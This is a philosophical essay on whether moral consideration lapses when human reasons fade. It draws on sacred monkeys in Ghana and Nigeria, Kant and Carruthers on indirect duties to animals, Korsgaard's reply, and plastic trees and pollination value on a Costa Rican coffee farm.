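# Does moral consideration lapse when the human reasons for it fade?

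## What it means for moral consideration to lapse

An entity has moral status if it matters morally in its own right, so that people can wrong it and not just damage it. Healthy adult humans have moral status on nearly every view, but philosophers disagree about animals, trees, rivers and machines. People give an entity moral consideration whenever they give it weight in a moral decision, whether or not it has moral status. Much of the consideration given to animals, forests and holy places came from human-centred reasons, which rest on human interests, character, feelings or culture. Such reasons can fade, and it is then not obvious what people still owe the entity.

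The village of Tafi Atome in eastern Ghana offers a small example. Its people once protected the surrounding forest and its mona monkeys as sacred. Christianity arrived about a century ago, and according to PRI's *African vacations and ecotourism* (2010), an American radio network's report from the village, people then cut down trees and killed monkeys to defy the old beliefs. They stopped protecting the monkeys when they lost their reverence for them, although the monkeys themselves had not changed. Tourism has since given the villagers a new reason to keep monkeys alive.

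### Status, recognition and protection

Someone who says that the monkeys of Tafi Atome lost their moral standing might mean that they lost protection, recognition, or moral status. They certainly lost protection, since the rules and habits that had guarded them no longer did. They probably also lost recognition, meaning people's acceptance that they had moral status, though it is hard to know whether the villagers had ever thought of them in that way. We can't tell from village history whether they lost moral status itself, because history records how people treated the monkeys, not how they ought to have treated them.

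The distinction matters because the three don't always change together. In the twin Ghanaian villages of Boabeng and Fiema, tradition makes the monkeys "children of the gods", and villagers have buried dead ones with rites much like those for people. In the early 1970s members of a sect called the Saviour Church settled nearby and ignored the taboo. Killing reduced the monkeys' numbers so much that the traditional authorities asked the state for a wildlife sanctuary with bye-laws. Years later Attuquayefio and Gyampoh surveyed 137 residents for *The Boabeng-Fiema Monkey Sanctuary, Ghana*. Of those who said they would leave a monkey alone if it came into the house, 79% gave the wildlife laws as their reason and 21% gave the taboo. Reverence has not died out there, but the law now provides much of the protection that reverence once provided alone. In *Growing population of the critically endangered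 white-thighed colobus monkey*, Kankam, Antwi-Bosiako and colleagues (2023) report that the sanctuary's colobus monkeys increased from 128 in 1990 to 451 in 2020. They credit belief, state management and tourist money together, but say they did not investigate the causes.

Two Igbo communities in south-eastern Nigeria, Akpugoeze and Lagwa, come closer to a case of protection without the belief behind it. A taboo against killing Sclater's monkey, a threatened species that lives only in Nigeria, comes from a traditional religion that hardly anyone there now professes. Baker, Olubode and colleagues (2014), in *Role of local culture, religion, and human attitudes in the conservation*, interviewed 410 residents and found eight declared adherents. The monkeys raid crops, and most residents would rather not have them around, yet 90% said that killing one was never acceptable. Declared religion is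 a crude measure of belief, since shrine priests reported that people still consulted them in secret. But the taboo has held up fairly well. Baker, Tanimola and Olubode (2017), in *Complexities of local cultural protection in conservation*, counted 339 monkeys in the core of Akpugoeze, up from 249 in 2010, although many had grown warier of people.

People keep the taboo mostly because they fear the shrine in Akpugoeze and their neighbours in Lagwa. Neither fear amounts to accepting that a monkey matters in its own right, so protection is weak evidence that people recognise the monkeys' moral status. Even where people do recognise it, their recognition doesn't create that status, except on theories that make moral status depend on recognition.

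### What can happen to a reason

A reason for moral consideration can be obsolete, contested, or unsound from the start. An obsolete reason was once sound but no longer applies. If villagers spare monkeys because visitors pay to see them, that reason becomes obsolete when the visitors stop coming. A contested reason is one that people dispute, as the Saviour Church settlers disputed the taboo at Boabeng-Fiema. Dispute alone does not remove a reason, since those who dispute it may be wrong. Other reasons were never sound. People in Akpugoeze traditionally regard the monkeys as the property of two local deities. If those deities do not exist, nobody ever had that reason to spare a monkey, and conversion to Christianity removed a mistaken belief.

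Whether moral consideration lapses depends largely on how the reason for it is worded. If the monkeys really are sacred, they stay sacred when nobody believes it any more. If the reason is instead that people hold the monkeys sacred, so that killing one would grieve the believers, it disappears with the last believer. Anyone who argues that a monkey's claims fade along with a culture needs the second reason, though the believers themselves presumably meant the first.

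### Direct and indirect duties

The grief of believers is a good reason to spare a monkey, but it is a reason for the believers' sake. Philosophers distinguish direct duties, which people owe to the entity itself, from indirect duties, which concern the entity but are owed to someone else. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics* gives two examples of indirect duties. I may not harm your pet, because it is yours and I would be harming you, and I may not destroy an old tree in the town square for fun, because many people care for it. Immanuel Kant thought all duties regarding animals were indirect, because cruelty to animals makes people treat one another worse. The taboo at Akpugoeze looks similar. If the monkeys belong to the deities, then whoever kills one has wronged the deities, and the costly burial that tradition required of the killer was usually a way of appeasing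 them.

The American philosopher Mary Anne Warren included the difference in what has become a classic definition of moral status, quoted in full in *Against Moral Intrinsicalism* (Delon, 2015). On her definition, an entity has moral status if moral agents (beings who can act rightly or wrongly) have or can have obligations toward it. They may not treat it in just any way they please, and they must give weight to its needs, interests or well-being. The obligation has to hold "because its needs have moral importance in their own right", and not only because protecting the entity may benefit people.

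That last condition excludes some reasons for treating a being as if it had moral status. Some philosophers think people should treat every human being as having full moral status, the highest degree of it, even if a few lack it, because letting everyone draw the line for themselves would lead to the mistreatment of people who do have it. This may be an excellent reason, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* points out, it gives no moral status to the human beings who lack it, because it is a reason for the sake of others.

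Warren's definition also leaves out things that have no welfare but that people rightly value for their own sake. Delon borrows Frances Kamm's point that a painting can count in its own right, but one cannot act for its sake as one can for the sake of a bird. People ought not to treat the *Mona Lisa* as disposable, but on this view they owe it nothing. Environmental philosophers disagree with many others about whether a species or an ecosystem is more like the painting or the bird.

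### The argument from a lost reason

With these terms in hand, the reasoning that would let moral consideration lapse fits into three steps.

1. People gave the entity moral consideration for reason R.
2. R has gone.
3. So people no longer owe the entity moral consideration.

As it stands this does not follow. Step 1 is a piece of history about why people did something, and step 3 is a claim about what they ought to do. To get from one to the other the argument needs two more premises:

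- **The ground premise:** R was the ground of what people owed the entity, and not merely evidence for it or a motive for acting on it.
- **The no-other-ground premise:** nothing else is now a sufficient ground for it.

A ground, in this sense, is the fact that gives an entity moral status. Delon uses the example of a pig, which has moral status because it is sentient, has a complex emotional life and can flourish or fail to. The pig's squeal is evidence of some of this, and a visitor's pity is a motive for treating the pig better. If the pig falls silent and the visitor goes home, the evidence and the motive are gone, but the pig may be in as much pain as before. Peter Harrison, who doubts that animals are conscious, has observed that a creature in pain may be better off not showing it. He meant this as a point against inferring mental states from behaviour, but it also implies that pain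 can continue after the signs of it stop.

If R has gone and nothing else is a sufficient ground, people owe the entity nothing, whether or not R was ever a ground. The ground premise is needed for the words "no longer" in step 3, because moral status can lapse only if the entity had it and R was its ground. If R was only ever a motive, and there was no other ground either, the entity had no claim to lose. People would have been generous to it, or mistaken about it, and then stopped.

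People most easily forget to defend the no-other-ground premise, because the matter feels closed once they find that the old reason has gone. But moral consideration can have more than one ground. A father has at least two reasons not to kill his child, one from being its father and one from the child's own moral status. The second reason also binds every stranger, and it would remain if something ended the special bond between father and child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on some views where moral status comes in degrees, a being with two status-giving features ranks higher than a being with one. On those views, losing R could lower an entity's status without ending it.

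To show that no other ground exists, one has to check each candidate. Philosophers have proposed sophisticated thought, the potential for it, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, species membership, certain relationships, and being alive with a good of one's own. These candidates give quite different results for different entities, even where R is the same. Taboos at Akpugoeze protect both monkeys and groves of trees. Without the religion, the monkeys' capacity to suffer would still be a strong candidate, while the case for the trees would rest on the much more disputed idea that all living things have moral status. The no-other-ground premise is therefore probably false of the monkeys but may well be true of the groves.

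The argument that a duty ends when the human reasons for it fade is sound if the duty is indirect. If people should not fell an old tree only because it would upset the town, that duty ends when nobody in the town cares about the tree any more. But this does not show that the tree never had, or no longer has, a claim of its own. That conclusion would need a separate argument.

### Time-robust status

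Moral status that could not lapse in this way would have to be time-robust, and the term needs an exact meaning:

*An entity's moral status is time-robust if and only if, whenever two times differ only in human attitudes, interests or culture, the entity has the same moral status at both.*

The definition is modeled on an older formula about how moral properties depend on other properties. Philosophers say that one class of properties supervenes on another when there can be no difference in the first without some difference in the second. Applied to time, this means that an entity's status cannot change unless something changes besides what people feel, want or believe about it. Because no two real dates differ only in human attitudes, the definition requires a thought experiment in which we hold everything else fixed, vary the attitudes, and ask whether the status changes.

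Under this definition, a time-robust moral status can be low, and it can change if the entity itself changes. A monkey that dies, or an animal that permanently loses the capacity to feel anything, may lose moral status without any breach of time-robustness. The same is true when a change in attitudes leads people to change the entity, as when people stop revering a monkey and shoot it. When the entity is a human being, the definition concerns only other people's attitudes, because a person's own mental life is part of what that person is.

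Relational properties, and not only intrinsic ones, may be able to support a status like this. An intrinsic property, such as feeling pain, belongs to a thing considered by itself, while a relational property, such as being loved, depends on other things. Lori Gruen gives the best reason to distrust relational properties here, which is that people have long used appeals to popularity, usefulness and the like to exclude disfavoured groups. Elizabeth Anderson holds instead that whether a being counts morally depends deeply on the relations it can have with us. Delon sides partly with her, and his example of vulnerability shows that a relational property need not be easily lost. Breeders have made farm animals dependent on people, so these animals can come to harm where wild ones would manage. Their vulnerability is relational because it depends on their surroundings as well as on the animals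 themselves, and Delon argues that people owe protection directly to the animals because of it. This vulnerability remains when the farmer loses interest, and if anything it gets worse. So a relational account, on which moral status depends at least partly on an entity's relations to others, will fail the test if the relation is being loved but may pass it if the relation is dependence.

Seven cases test the two premises and the definition. In the first two, people protect animals for the sake of human character and nature for the sake of human wants, and the ground premise is the one most in doubt. In the third, the last human being is about to die, which removes every human-centred reason at once. The fourth concerns temples and rivers that courts treat as persons, and raises the question of what a culture can create and then withdraw. The fifth and sixth, a human being nobody cares about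 and a companion robot that somebody cares about, are hard cases for relational accounts. The seventh is the most general, because if right and wrong themselves depended on human attitudes, it is unclear how any moral status could be time-robust.

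## An old dog and an astronaut's cat: duties to animals that rest on human character

In his lectures on ethics, Immanuel Kant discusses a man who shoots his dog because it has grown too old to work. Flattery quotes the passage in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*. Kant thinks the man acts wrongly but fails in no duty to the dog, because the dog "cannot judge". The man damages the humanity he ought to show other people, since "he who is cruel to animals becomes hard also in his dealings with men". In the same lecture, Kant adds that a dog's long and faithful service deserves a reward, much as a person's would, and that a master should keep an old dog until it dies.

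The dog is no longer useful, so one human-centred reason for looking after it has already gone. Kant finds a second reason in the owner's character, and the dog's life now depends on that one.

Kant did not deny that dogs feel pain. As Flattery explains, he thought people must act for a being's own sake only if it has dignity, or unconditional value. He also thought that only rationally autonomous beings, those that can govern themselves by reason, have dignity. On this view, human beings have moral status because they reason, not because they can suffer, so nobody owes a dog anything on account of its pain.

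### Kant's argument in three steps

Flattery sets the argument out like this:

1. If people regularly treat animals badly, they become more likely to treat humans badly.
2. People ought to avoid doing things that would make them more likely to treat humans badly.
3. So people ought to avoid treating animals badly.

He uses "treating animals badly" to mean treating them in ways that would be wrong if they had moral status. He takes step 2 for granted. The argument depends mostly on step 1, which he calls a plausible empirical claim that he cannot adequately defend, though he describes how it might work. Someone who kicks stray dogs sees their pained reactions and has to override his own reluctance to cause pain. If he does this often enough, he weakens that reluctance, which also helps keep him from hurting people.

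The word "regularly" matters here because Kant's man shoots one dog, once, perhaps with regret, and it's hard to believe that this alone makes him a danger to his neighbours. Flattery also notes that Kant's duty is, strictly speaking, an imperfect one, which leaves people some latitude about how and when to fulfil it. Such a duty gives an old dog little protection.

Kant's words allow two readings. On the causal reading, which Flattery formulates, cruelty to animals is wrong because it leads to cruelty to people. This reading depends on the facts about human behaviour. On the other reading, the man damages something in himself that he has a duty to keep. Kant takes this view in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), where he treats cruelty to animals as a breach of a person's duty to himself. Such cruelty dulls a person's feeling for the suffering of animals, and so weakens a natural disposition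 that is very useful to morality in dealings with other people. A man could break this duty without ever harming another person, because his principles might restrain him after his sympathy had gone.

### Does cruelty to animals lead to cruelty to people?

The best-known test of the causal reading is a Massachusetts study, *The Relationship of Animal Abuse to Violence and Other Forms of Antisocial Behavior* (Arluke, Levin and colleagues, 1999). It compared the state criminal records of 153 people whom an animal protection society had prosecuted for cruelty between 1975 and 1986 with those of 153 neighbours, matched one to one by sex and approximate age. About 37% of the abusers had a record of violent crime, against 7% of the neighbours.

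That is a large difference, but two other results weaken it as evidence for Kant's view. The abusers were also about four times as likely as their neighbours to have a record of property crime, and they had more drug and public-order offences. A loss of sympathy for suffering does not easily explain burglary. And the cruelty to animals was no more likely to come before the violence than after it, though it would have to come first to be the cause.

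Criminologists have two explanations for findings like these. The graduation hypothesis is that people start by harming animals and move on to humans. The generalised deviance hypothesis is that some people commit all kinds of offences, including cruelty to animals. The Massachusetts results favour the second explanation. So does *Testing the Specificity Postulate of the Violence Graduation Hypothesis* (Walters, 2013), which pooled earlier studies and found that cruelty to animals was about as closely associated with non-violent offending as with violent offending.

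None of this shows that cruelty to animals causes violence. Matching abusers with neighbours removes some rival explanations, such as living in a rough area, but not others, such as a violent childhood home that could produce both kinds of cruelty. Court records also cover only people who got caught, and those whom a charity takes to court are probably worse than the average owner who kicks a dog. To establish step 1, researchers would have to show that people who become crueller to animals then treat people worse than they otherwise would have, and that experiment would be unethical. However, criminal records can also miss the effect Kant described. He spoke of becoming "hard", and a man can become a colder father or a meaner employer without acquiring a criminal record. So step 1 is unproven, though the evidence doesn't refute it.

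On the causal reading, if the link failed, the duty would fail too, at least for anyone whose cruelty to animals did not affect how they treated people. The dog would suffer just as much whether or not the link held. If the link had never existed, Kant's reason was unsound from the start and the man never had this duty regarding his dog. If it once existed and people then learned to keep the two kinds of conduct separate, the reason became obsolete. If some people turned out to be gentler with their families after taking out their anger on a dog, the same concern for human beings would even count in favour of letting them do it.

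The reading on which the man owes the duty to himself is safer, because it doesn't need a link with violence. But it still depends on the empirical claim that cruelty to animals dulls the same feeling that people need in dealing with one another. If sympathy with dogs and sympathy with people were separate dispositions, a man could lose the first and keep the second, and he would have damaged nothing that Kant gave him a reason to preserve. Whether they are separate is the main point at issue in the most developed modern theory of this kind.

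### The astronaut's cat

Peter Carruthers, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, set out that theory in *The Animals Issue* (1992). He is a contractualist, meaning he thinks moral rules are those that rational agents would agree on to govern how they treat one another. In the version he takes from John Rawls, the agents choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents, tastes or place in society. In the one he takes from T. M. Scanlon, they know all this but look for rules that nobody who wanted agreement could reasonably reject.

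Only rational agents take part in either agreement, and Carruthers sets a demanding standard for being one. In a later essay also titled *The Animals Issue*, he requires a creature to be able to govern its behaviour by universal rules and to think about the costs and benefits of everyone's adopting them. He assumes that most animals suffer, and consciously, but that practically none of them can do this. So they have no standing, his word for moral status. (He brings in infants and senile people by a separate argument from social stability.)

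Tom Regan, a defender of animal rights, replied that agents who don't know their sex or talents should not know their species either, in which case they would protect every species. In the chapter *Contractualism and Animals*, Carruthers answers that this would undo the theory's account of what morality is. He thinks people constructed morality to make cooperative life possible, and that a contract which left this out could no longer explain where moral notions come from or why anyone should care about them. He also rejects the idea of having some agents speak for animals, as a lawyer might speak for a pet in a dispute over a will. The contract is supposed to produce moral beliefs, and nobody would appoint such a spokesman without already believing that animals deserve protection.

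This leaves Carruthers with a problem that he takes seriously. Nearly everyone believes that it is wrong to torture a cat, and a moral theory that could not accommodate this belief would be in trouble. The obvious solution is that torturing a cat upsets people who love animals. He tests this with a story about an astronaut named Astrid. She has left Earth in a rocket that will carry her out of the solar system, and she will never again have contact with another human being. She has with her a cat and the *Mona Lisa*, which she legitimately owns. After some years she gets bored. In one version she takes the glass off the painting and throws darts at it, and in the other she ties the cat to the wall and throws darts at the cat.

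Carruthers is prepared to say that Astrid does nothing wrong to the painting, since nobody will ever see it again. But throwing darts at the cat is surely wrong, and since nobody will ever learn of it, the feelings of animal lovers can't be what makes it wrong. He adds that imaginary cases are a fair test because people's responses to them are real. The story is a good test of any reason that rests on other people's feelings, because it removes everyone else but keeps the cat's pain. Most readers will probably think that the pain is what makes the act wrong.

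Carruthers thinks it points to Astrid. In a later chapter of the book, *Contractualism and Character*, he argues that some acts are seriously wrong only because of what they show about the person who does them. Suppose Astrid's grandfather, who often said he didn't care what happened to his corpse, dies on board, and Astrid cuts up the corpse out of boredom and feeds it to the cat. She harms nobody and violates no right, yet Carruthers thinks she acts wrongly because she shows contempt for her grandfather or for humanity in general. In a second example, Jane, a doctor, watches a man collapse in a hotel bar full of doctors and stays seated out of laziness. Others reach him at once, as she knew they would, and he had no special claim on her, but Carruthers thinks she is at fault because she shows a lack of compassion.

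Carruthers uses the contract to explain why character matters. Rational agents know that people often act on the spur of the moment, without working out what the rules require, and that everyone will need help at some point. So besides agreeing to follow rules, they would require one another to develop dispositions such as a ready sympathy for suffering. Astrid's treatment of the cat shows that she lacks this sympathy. She will never meet another person, but Carruthers says she is still at fault because, like everyone else, she had a duty to become the right sort of person.

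This theory handles Astrid better than Kant's causal argument does, because she is alone in her rocket and cannot become hard in her dealings with other people. It also fits the Massachusetts data better. Carruthers needs cruelty to animals to be a sign of bad character, which it can be without preceding or causing violence. If a general antisocial tendency lies behind both animal abuse and violence, the abuse may be quite good evidence of that tendency. Carruthers cites an officer of Britain's Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals, who told him that the society had voluminous evidence of such a link and nearly always based its prosecutions on it. This is weaker evidence than the matched comparison in Massachusetts, because a society that chooses its cases with the link in mind will naturally find it in its files.

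The examples don't quite establish what Carruthers wants, however. They show, if one accepts them, that an act can be wrong for what it reveals about character even when it harms no one. But the corpse feels nothing and the man in the bar gets his help, so neither case has a victim whose treatment could explain the wrong instead, whereas the cat is a victim. Carruthers admits that common sense puts the wrong in what happens to the cat, and he tries to explain this away. He says that a kind person helps an animal for the animal's sake, because that is what it means to have the right sort of sympathy. On his account, people then wrongly infer from this fact about motives that the animal has standing. His explanation is possible, but it would explain the belief equally well if the belief were true.

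### A culture where the same act shows nothing

If an act is wrong because of what it shows about a person's character, its wrongness depends on what it shows, which Carruthers acknowledges can vary widely. He lists some features of modern Western life that tie feelings about animals to feelings about people. Many people keep pets and treat them as honorary humans. Most city-dwellers have no direct contact with any other animals. Parents use animals as examples when they teach right and wrong, so the first moral rule a child hears may be not to pull out the cat's whiskers. In a society like this, someone who can torture a pet probably has a character flaw that will affect people too.

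Carruthers then imagines a society without these customs. Its members slowly strangle a dog because they think this makes the meat taste better, and it never occurs to them that this has anything to do with how they treat one another. If there is in fact no connection, he says, their act may show no cruelty, although the same act would if someone from a pet-keeping society did it. He concludes that animals have only a "fairly minimal and culturally determined" place in morality. His later essay describes moral criticism of what people do to animals as "culturally local".

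Two men each hang a dog, and the dogs take equally long to die. One man grew up with a spaniel and the other did not. On Carruthers's view the first man acts wrongly and the second may not, though nothing about the dogs explains the difference. The same holds if the two men are the same age and live in the same village a century apart, and pet-keeping came into fashion or went out of it in between.

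In this example, dogs lose the protection of a duty that people had regarding them, but they don't lose moral status, because Carruthers thinks they never had any. His theory therefore doesn't violate time-robustness, since an animal that never has standing has the same standing at all times.

Carruthers can't accept, as it stands, the defence that the strangler must be cruel wherever he lives because he watches a creature suffer and carries on for the sake of a better dinner. Carruthers counts cruelty as a vice because it tends to come out in the treatment of people. A disposition that never did so would not be the vice he is talking about, even if it led to the same treatment of the dog. To call it a vice anyway, one has to hold that the suffering of dogs matters apart from its connection with people, which he denies.

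Carruthers thinks that even in a pet-keeping society, people can keep their sympathy for animals separate from their sympathy for people. A brutal butcher may be a loving parent. Laboratory technicians who test detergents on animals, and farm-hands whose work makes animals suffer, can become numb to that suffering without becoming less kind to people. He finds nothing cruel in what they do, since they also have a non-trivial motive, earning a living. He is more critical of people who hunt for sport, because enjoying power and violent domination may well affect how they treat other people. He still thinks it is wrong to torment animals for fun or for no reason, and wrong for a driver who has hit a dog to leave it howling by the road because he is late for the hairdresser.

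### How much protection human reasons can give

The philosopher David Boonin-Vail thinks Carruthers's premises imply more than Carruthers concludes from them. In *Contractarianism Gone Wild* (1994), Boonin-Vail accepts contractualism for the sake of argument and tries to show that it implies factory farming is wrong.

Boonin-Vail begins with the distress of animal lovers. Carruthers had allowed that this distress gives people some reason not to hurt animals in public, but thought that one could tell people upset by factory farms not to think about them. Boonin-Vail replies that some people do think about them and get upset. An agent behind the veil of ignorance doesn't know whether she will be one of these people or someone who would only have to eat her pasta with tomato sauce instead of meat sauce. She should avoid the distress, which is the worse outcome, so she will agree to a rule against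 making animals suffer in private as well as in public.

Carruthers compared the complaint about factory farming with complaints about other people's private sex lives. Boonin-Vail thinks the comparison fails, because a ban on gay sex would harm gay people far more than knowing about gay sex distresses those who disapprove, while a ban on factory farming would deprive consumers of only something trivial. He concedes that distress might matter more in other cases than he expects, and that contractualists would then have to condemn private conduct most people think harmless. He would consider that an objection to contractualism, but not to his account of what it implies.

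Carruthers's later essay contains a possible reply, because it forbids the contracting agents to appeal to moral beliefs, their own or anyone else's. This might rule out people's distress at factory farms if they feel it only because they believe the farms are wrong. But much of this distress is probably plain sympathy, which comes before any theory about the standing of animals and which Carruthers calls admirable. So the reply seems to answer only part of the objection.

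Boonin-Vail's other argument is about character. A farm-hand could usually earn a living some other way, and preferring a job that hurts animals to a similar one that doesn't is trivial. Where a worker has no other choice, the contracting agents should ask whether an economy ought to contain such jobs at all. If the same resources could pay for harmless work, only people who wanted to hurt animals would miss the old jobs.

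Carruthers also leaves out the customers. Someone who buys meat lasagna when there is vegetable lasagna on the shelf gets a little more pleasure or convenience, but animals suffer a good deal for it, in ways he would perhaps rather not watch. Boonin-Vail compares him to a man who could not bring himself to murder his wife but can, with a clear conscience, hire someone else to do it. This seems to me Boonin-Vail's best point, or at least the one Carruthers is least equipped to answer, because consumers' motives are trivial by Carruthers's own standard.

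Boonin-Vail also claims that whatever rules the agents settle on will give animals a standing as "full" as the one Carruthers gives to some human beings. If that is right, animals get more than indirect protection. But his case against factory farming doesn't depend on this claim, and it bases protection on the same reasons Carruthers does, the distress and character of human beings. It extends the protection much further but doesn't make it more secure. The argument from distress requires that an agent behind the veil might turn out to be an animal lover, so it fails in a world where nobody is one.

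The political theorist Robert Garner objects that protection derived from human interests stays open to repeal. People who protect animals for human benefit may stop when their interests change, and the animals then have no claim against the decision. Any law can be repealed, including the law against murder, but a parliament that legalised murder would wrong the victims. If the only reason for a law against cruelty is its effect on people, a parliament wrongs nobody by repealing it once that effect has gone.

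Carruthers himself recommends something close to this. He thinks the link between sympathy for animals and sympathy for people has become too strong, because millions of human beings are starving and concern for animals distracts people from them. He would therefore like to "roll back the tide of current popular concern with animal welfare". On his theory, much of the wrongness of cruelty depends on customs such as pet-keeping and the way parents teach children, and people may have good moral reasons to change those customs. Changing them would make some cruelty permissible that is now wrong, and would not break any duty to an animal.

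### Korsgaard's reply on Kant's behalf

In his lecture notes, *Contractualism on animals (2)*, Carruthers presents a choice between contractualism, which allows only indirect duties toward animals, and utilitarianism, which gives animals the same moral standing as people. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard offers a third option in *Fellow Creatures* (2018). She argues that Kant misunderstood what followed from his own ethics, and that people have duties to animals themselves.

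Korsgaard's argument starts from how people pursue what is good for them. A man who wants relief from pain takes that relief to be worth having, and expects others to see a reason not to interfere. But Korsgaard also holds that something can be good only by being good for someone. So if his relief matters, it matters because he matters, and in pursuing it he treats himself as what Kant calls an end in itself.

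Korsgaard then asks what the man in pain thinks matters about himself. Kant's answer was the man's rational nature. Korsgaard thinks this conflates two ways of being an end in itself. One is to be a source of moral laws, able to bind oneself and others by reasoning, which only rational beings can do. The other is to be someone whose good the laws must take into account. The man needs reason to claim that his relief matters, but he makes the claim on behalf of a creature for whom things can go well or badly. Much of what people value for themselves, such as food, safety and company, is good for them because they are creatures of this kind, and other animals are too. If the man's good matters for this reason, he cannot consistently deny that theirs does.

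The disputed step is the claim about what a person values when he values himself. A more orthodox Kantian could say that the man's relief matters because a rational being has chosen it, so nothing follows about dogs. But then his pain would matter only because of his choice, which is an odd account of why a toothache is bad. Most people would say they choose to be rid of a toothache because it is already bad. Carruthers would object to an earlier step, since he thinks there are no moral claims until rational agents agree on some. Korsgaard can agree that only rational agents make moral laws, but whom those laws protect is a separate question. Carruthers's answer to it depends on his whole picture of morality as an arrangement for human cooperation.

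If her argument works, Kant's man wrongs his dog by shooting it. The dog is too old to be useful, but things can still be good or bad for it, and the reason to spare it doesn't depend on how shooting it would affect him. Studies of criminal records would have no bearing on whether people owe anything to dogs. Astrid's cat would have the same claim in the rocket as on Earth, and so would the dog in a village that kept no pets. The argument applies only to creatures that can experience their own good, so it doesn't protect a tree in the same way.

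## Plastic trees in Los Angeles: protecting nature for what people want

In the early 1970s, Los Angeles County put more than 900 plastic trees and shrubs along the median strip of a major boulevard. A new drainage culvert had left only 11 to 18 inches of soil there, too little for real trees. The plastic ones had factory-made leaves and branches wired to plumbing pipes and stood in epoxy-coated rock. Vandals tore some down, and the county stopped planting plastic trees.

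The American constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe opens his 1974 essay *Ways Not to Think About Plastic Trees* with this story. The county probably did little harm, since no living tree could have grown on the strip. But Tribe thought the plastic trees fitted the assumptions of American environmental policy very well. Its statutes and cost-benefit studies protected nature for what people could get out of it. When campaigners wanted a wilderness left alone, the law pushed them to complain about lost hiking or views instead.

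Human wants matter more to the case for protecting trees than to the case for protecting dogs. Korsgaard's argument doesn't apply to trees, which feel nothing as far as anyone knows, and many people think the only reasons to protect a forest are human ones.

### A learned taste for wilderness

In 1973, the year before Tribe's essay, *Science* published the planner Martin Krieger's article *What's Wrong with Plastic Trees?* His answer was that probably very little was wrong with them. He argued that people learn to want to see redwoods or waterfalls, from advertising and from one another, rather than being born with the desire. If advertising could make people value rare places, it could also "create plentiful substitutes". A government could therefore guide people to want environments it can supply cheaply.

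Krieger expected the objection that a copy is not the real thing, and he answered it by comparing nature to art. He thought it snobbish to insist on an original painting if a forgery gives us the same experience, except that we know it is a forgery. He was also seriously concerned about fairness, and in another paper he argued that federal environmental policy made the rich richer and the poor poorer.

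Krieger was probably right that people learn to love wilderness, but that doesn't show that this love is arbitrary or that a good campaign could change it. People also learn arithmetic, which isn't arbitrary, and most adults keep the accent they picked up as children. Krieger's argument doesn't settle how far a government could redirect the taste for real forests, which is an empirical question.

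### What follows if substitutes are good enough

Tribe used Krieger's idea to argue against the policy of serving wants. Suppose that analysts with the best available methods could find no human want that real trees would serve better than plastic ones, once people had received the appropriate "education". If only wants count, there is no reason to choose the real trees, which cost more, die more easily and give no extra satisfaction. On this view, the case for protecting any threatened forest weakens as people get better at satisfying their wants artificially.

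Tribe assumes for the sake of argument that the only reason to protect a forest is that it serves certain human wants, and asks what follows. On that assumption, the forest loses its claim to protection when something else serves those wants as well for less money. The argument is logically valid. It doesn't predict that people will come to prefer plastic, and Tribe said he saw no imminent risk of a synthetic world.

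The example of plastic trees is no objection to someone who accepts them as substitutes for real ones, as the philosopher Charles Frankel did. In *The Rights of Nature*, he asks why plastic trees would not be as good as real ones if they served human interests equally well. He imagines a region where the trees harbour insects that carry a deadly sleeping sickness, and where the only effective poison also kills the trees and ruins the soil. He thinks almost everyone would choose plastic trees in that case, whatever their religion or metaphysics.

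Frankel adds that plastic trees ordinarily serve human interests very badly. They don't smell like trees, give off moisture, turn toward the sun or look fresh in the morning, and they don't have "an independent life of their own". He accuses critics like Tribe of confusing a theory about values with the values themselves. Someone can believe that all value depends on human interests and still love real trees, because what people prefer is separate from what they think makes things valuable.

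Most of the items on Frankel's list are engineering problems. A manufacturer could add scent, moisture, and motors to turn the leaves. The last item is different because no manufactured copy could have a life of its own in the way a tree does. Someone who wants to walk among living things doesn't get what she wants when copies fool her, even if she enjoys the walk. Krieger wrote of giving people "the feeling that they are experiencing nature", which would satisfy only those who wanted the feeling.

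A want can stop protecting a forest if a substitute satisfies it or if the want itself changes. Frankel has a good reply to the first problem, since many people want the forest and not just an experience of it. He has much less to say about the second. If a later generation wants only shade and a green view, his reasons for preferring real trees will no longer apply, and on his theory that generation would not be mistaken to choose plastic ones.

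### A coffee farm that stopped growing coffee

Ecologists have since put prices on some of the things forests do for people, and one of the best-known estimates shows how such a reason for protecting nature can disappear. Ricketts, Daily and colleagues (2004), in *Economic value of tropical forest to coffee production*, studied Finca Santa Fe, a 1,065-hectare coffee farm in Costa Rica where bees from nearby patches of forest visited the coffee flowers. The researchers pollinated some branches by hand and left others on the same plants to the bees. Within about 800 metres of the forest, hand-pollination didn't improve the crop, so the bees were already pollinating the flowers enough. At about 1,400 metres and beyond, hand-pollination raised seed weight by 8.3% and the share of flowers that set fruit by 11.5%, which together increased the yield by about 20.8%.

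To turn this into money, they assumed that the benefit reached one kilometre from the forest. Two patches, covering 157 hectares between them, were the only sizeable forest within that distance of 480 hectares of the farm. Coffee near forest yielded an extra 3.7 fanegas per hectare (a fanega is a local measure of berries), and each fanega brought in $34.75 after harvest costs:

480 hectares × 3.7 fanegas per hectare × $34.75 per fanega = $61,716 a year

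The sum is right, and it came to about 7% of the farm's income. But every number in it can change while the forest stays the same. The table gives their estimates under two assumptions about how large a patch bees need, then the results of putting other values into their equation.

| What is assumed | Yearly value of the two patches to the farm |
|---|---|
| Average coffee income, 2000–2003; only patches of 20 hectares or more supply enough bees | $62,000 |
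| The same, but patches of any size supply enough bees | $30,000 |
| Lowest coffee income in those years ($25 per fanega) | $44,000 |
| Highest coffee income in those years ($43 per fanega) | $76,000 |
| No coffee on the farm | $0 |

The second row illustrates Tribe's point about substitutes. If small woods nearby can also supply bees, the two large patches are worth half as much to the farm, even though they contain just as many trees and bees.

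In *Selling Out on Nature*, a 2006 commentary in the journal *Nature*, the ecologist Douglas McCauley reported that the farm replaced its coffee with pineapple soon after the study. Pineapple doesn't need pollinators, so the value of the forest's bees to the farm, he wrote, dropped from about $60,000 a year to zero. He concluded that conservationists should rely mainly on moral reasons for protecting nature, because markets change too easily.

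McCauley's commentary is the source for the switch, and other facts make it plausible. According to Ricketts and colleagues, coffee prices were low throughout the study, and in 2002 the managers considered abandoning the northern part of the farm. Pineapple was also spreading quickly in Costa Rica. TNI, a campaigning research institute, says the area planted with pineapple has grown by over 1000% since the mid-1990s, though a national trend can't confirm what one farm did.

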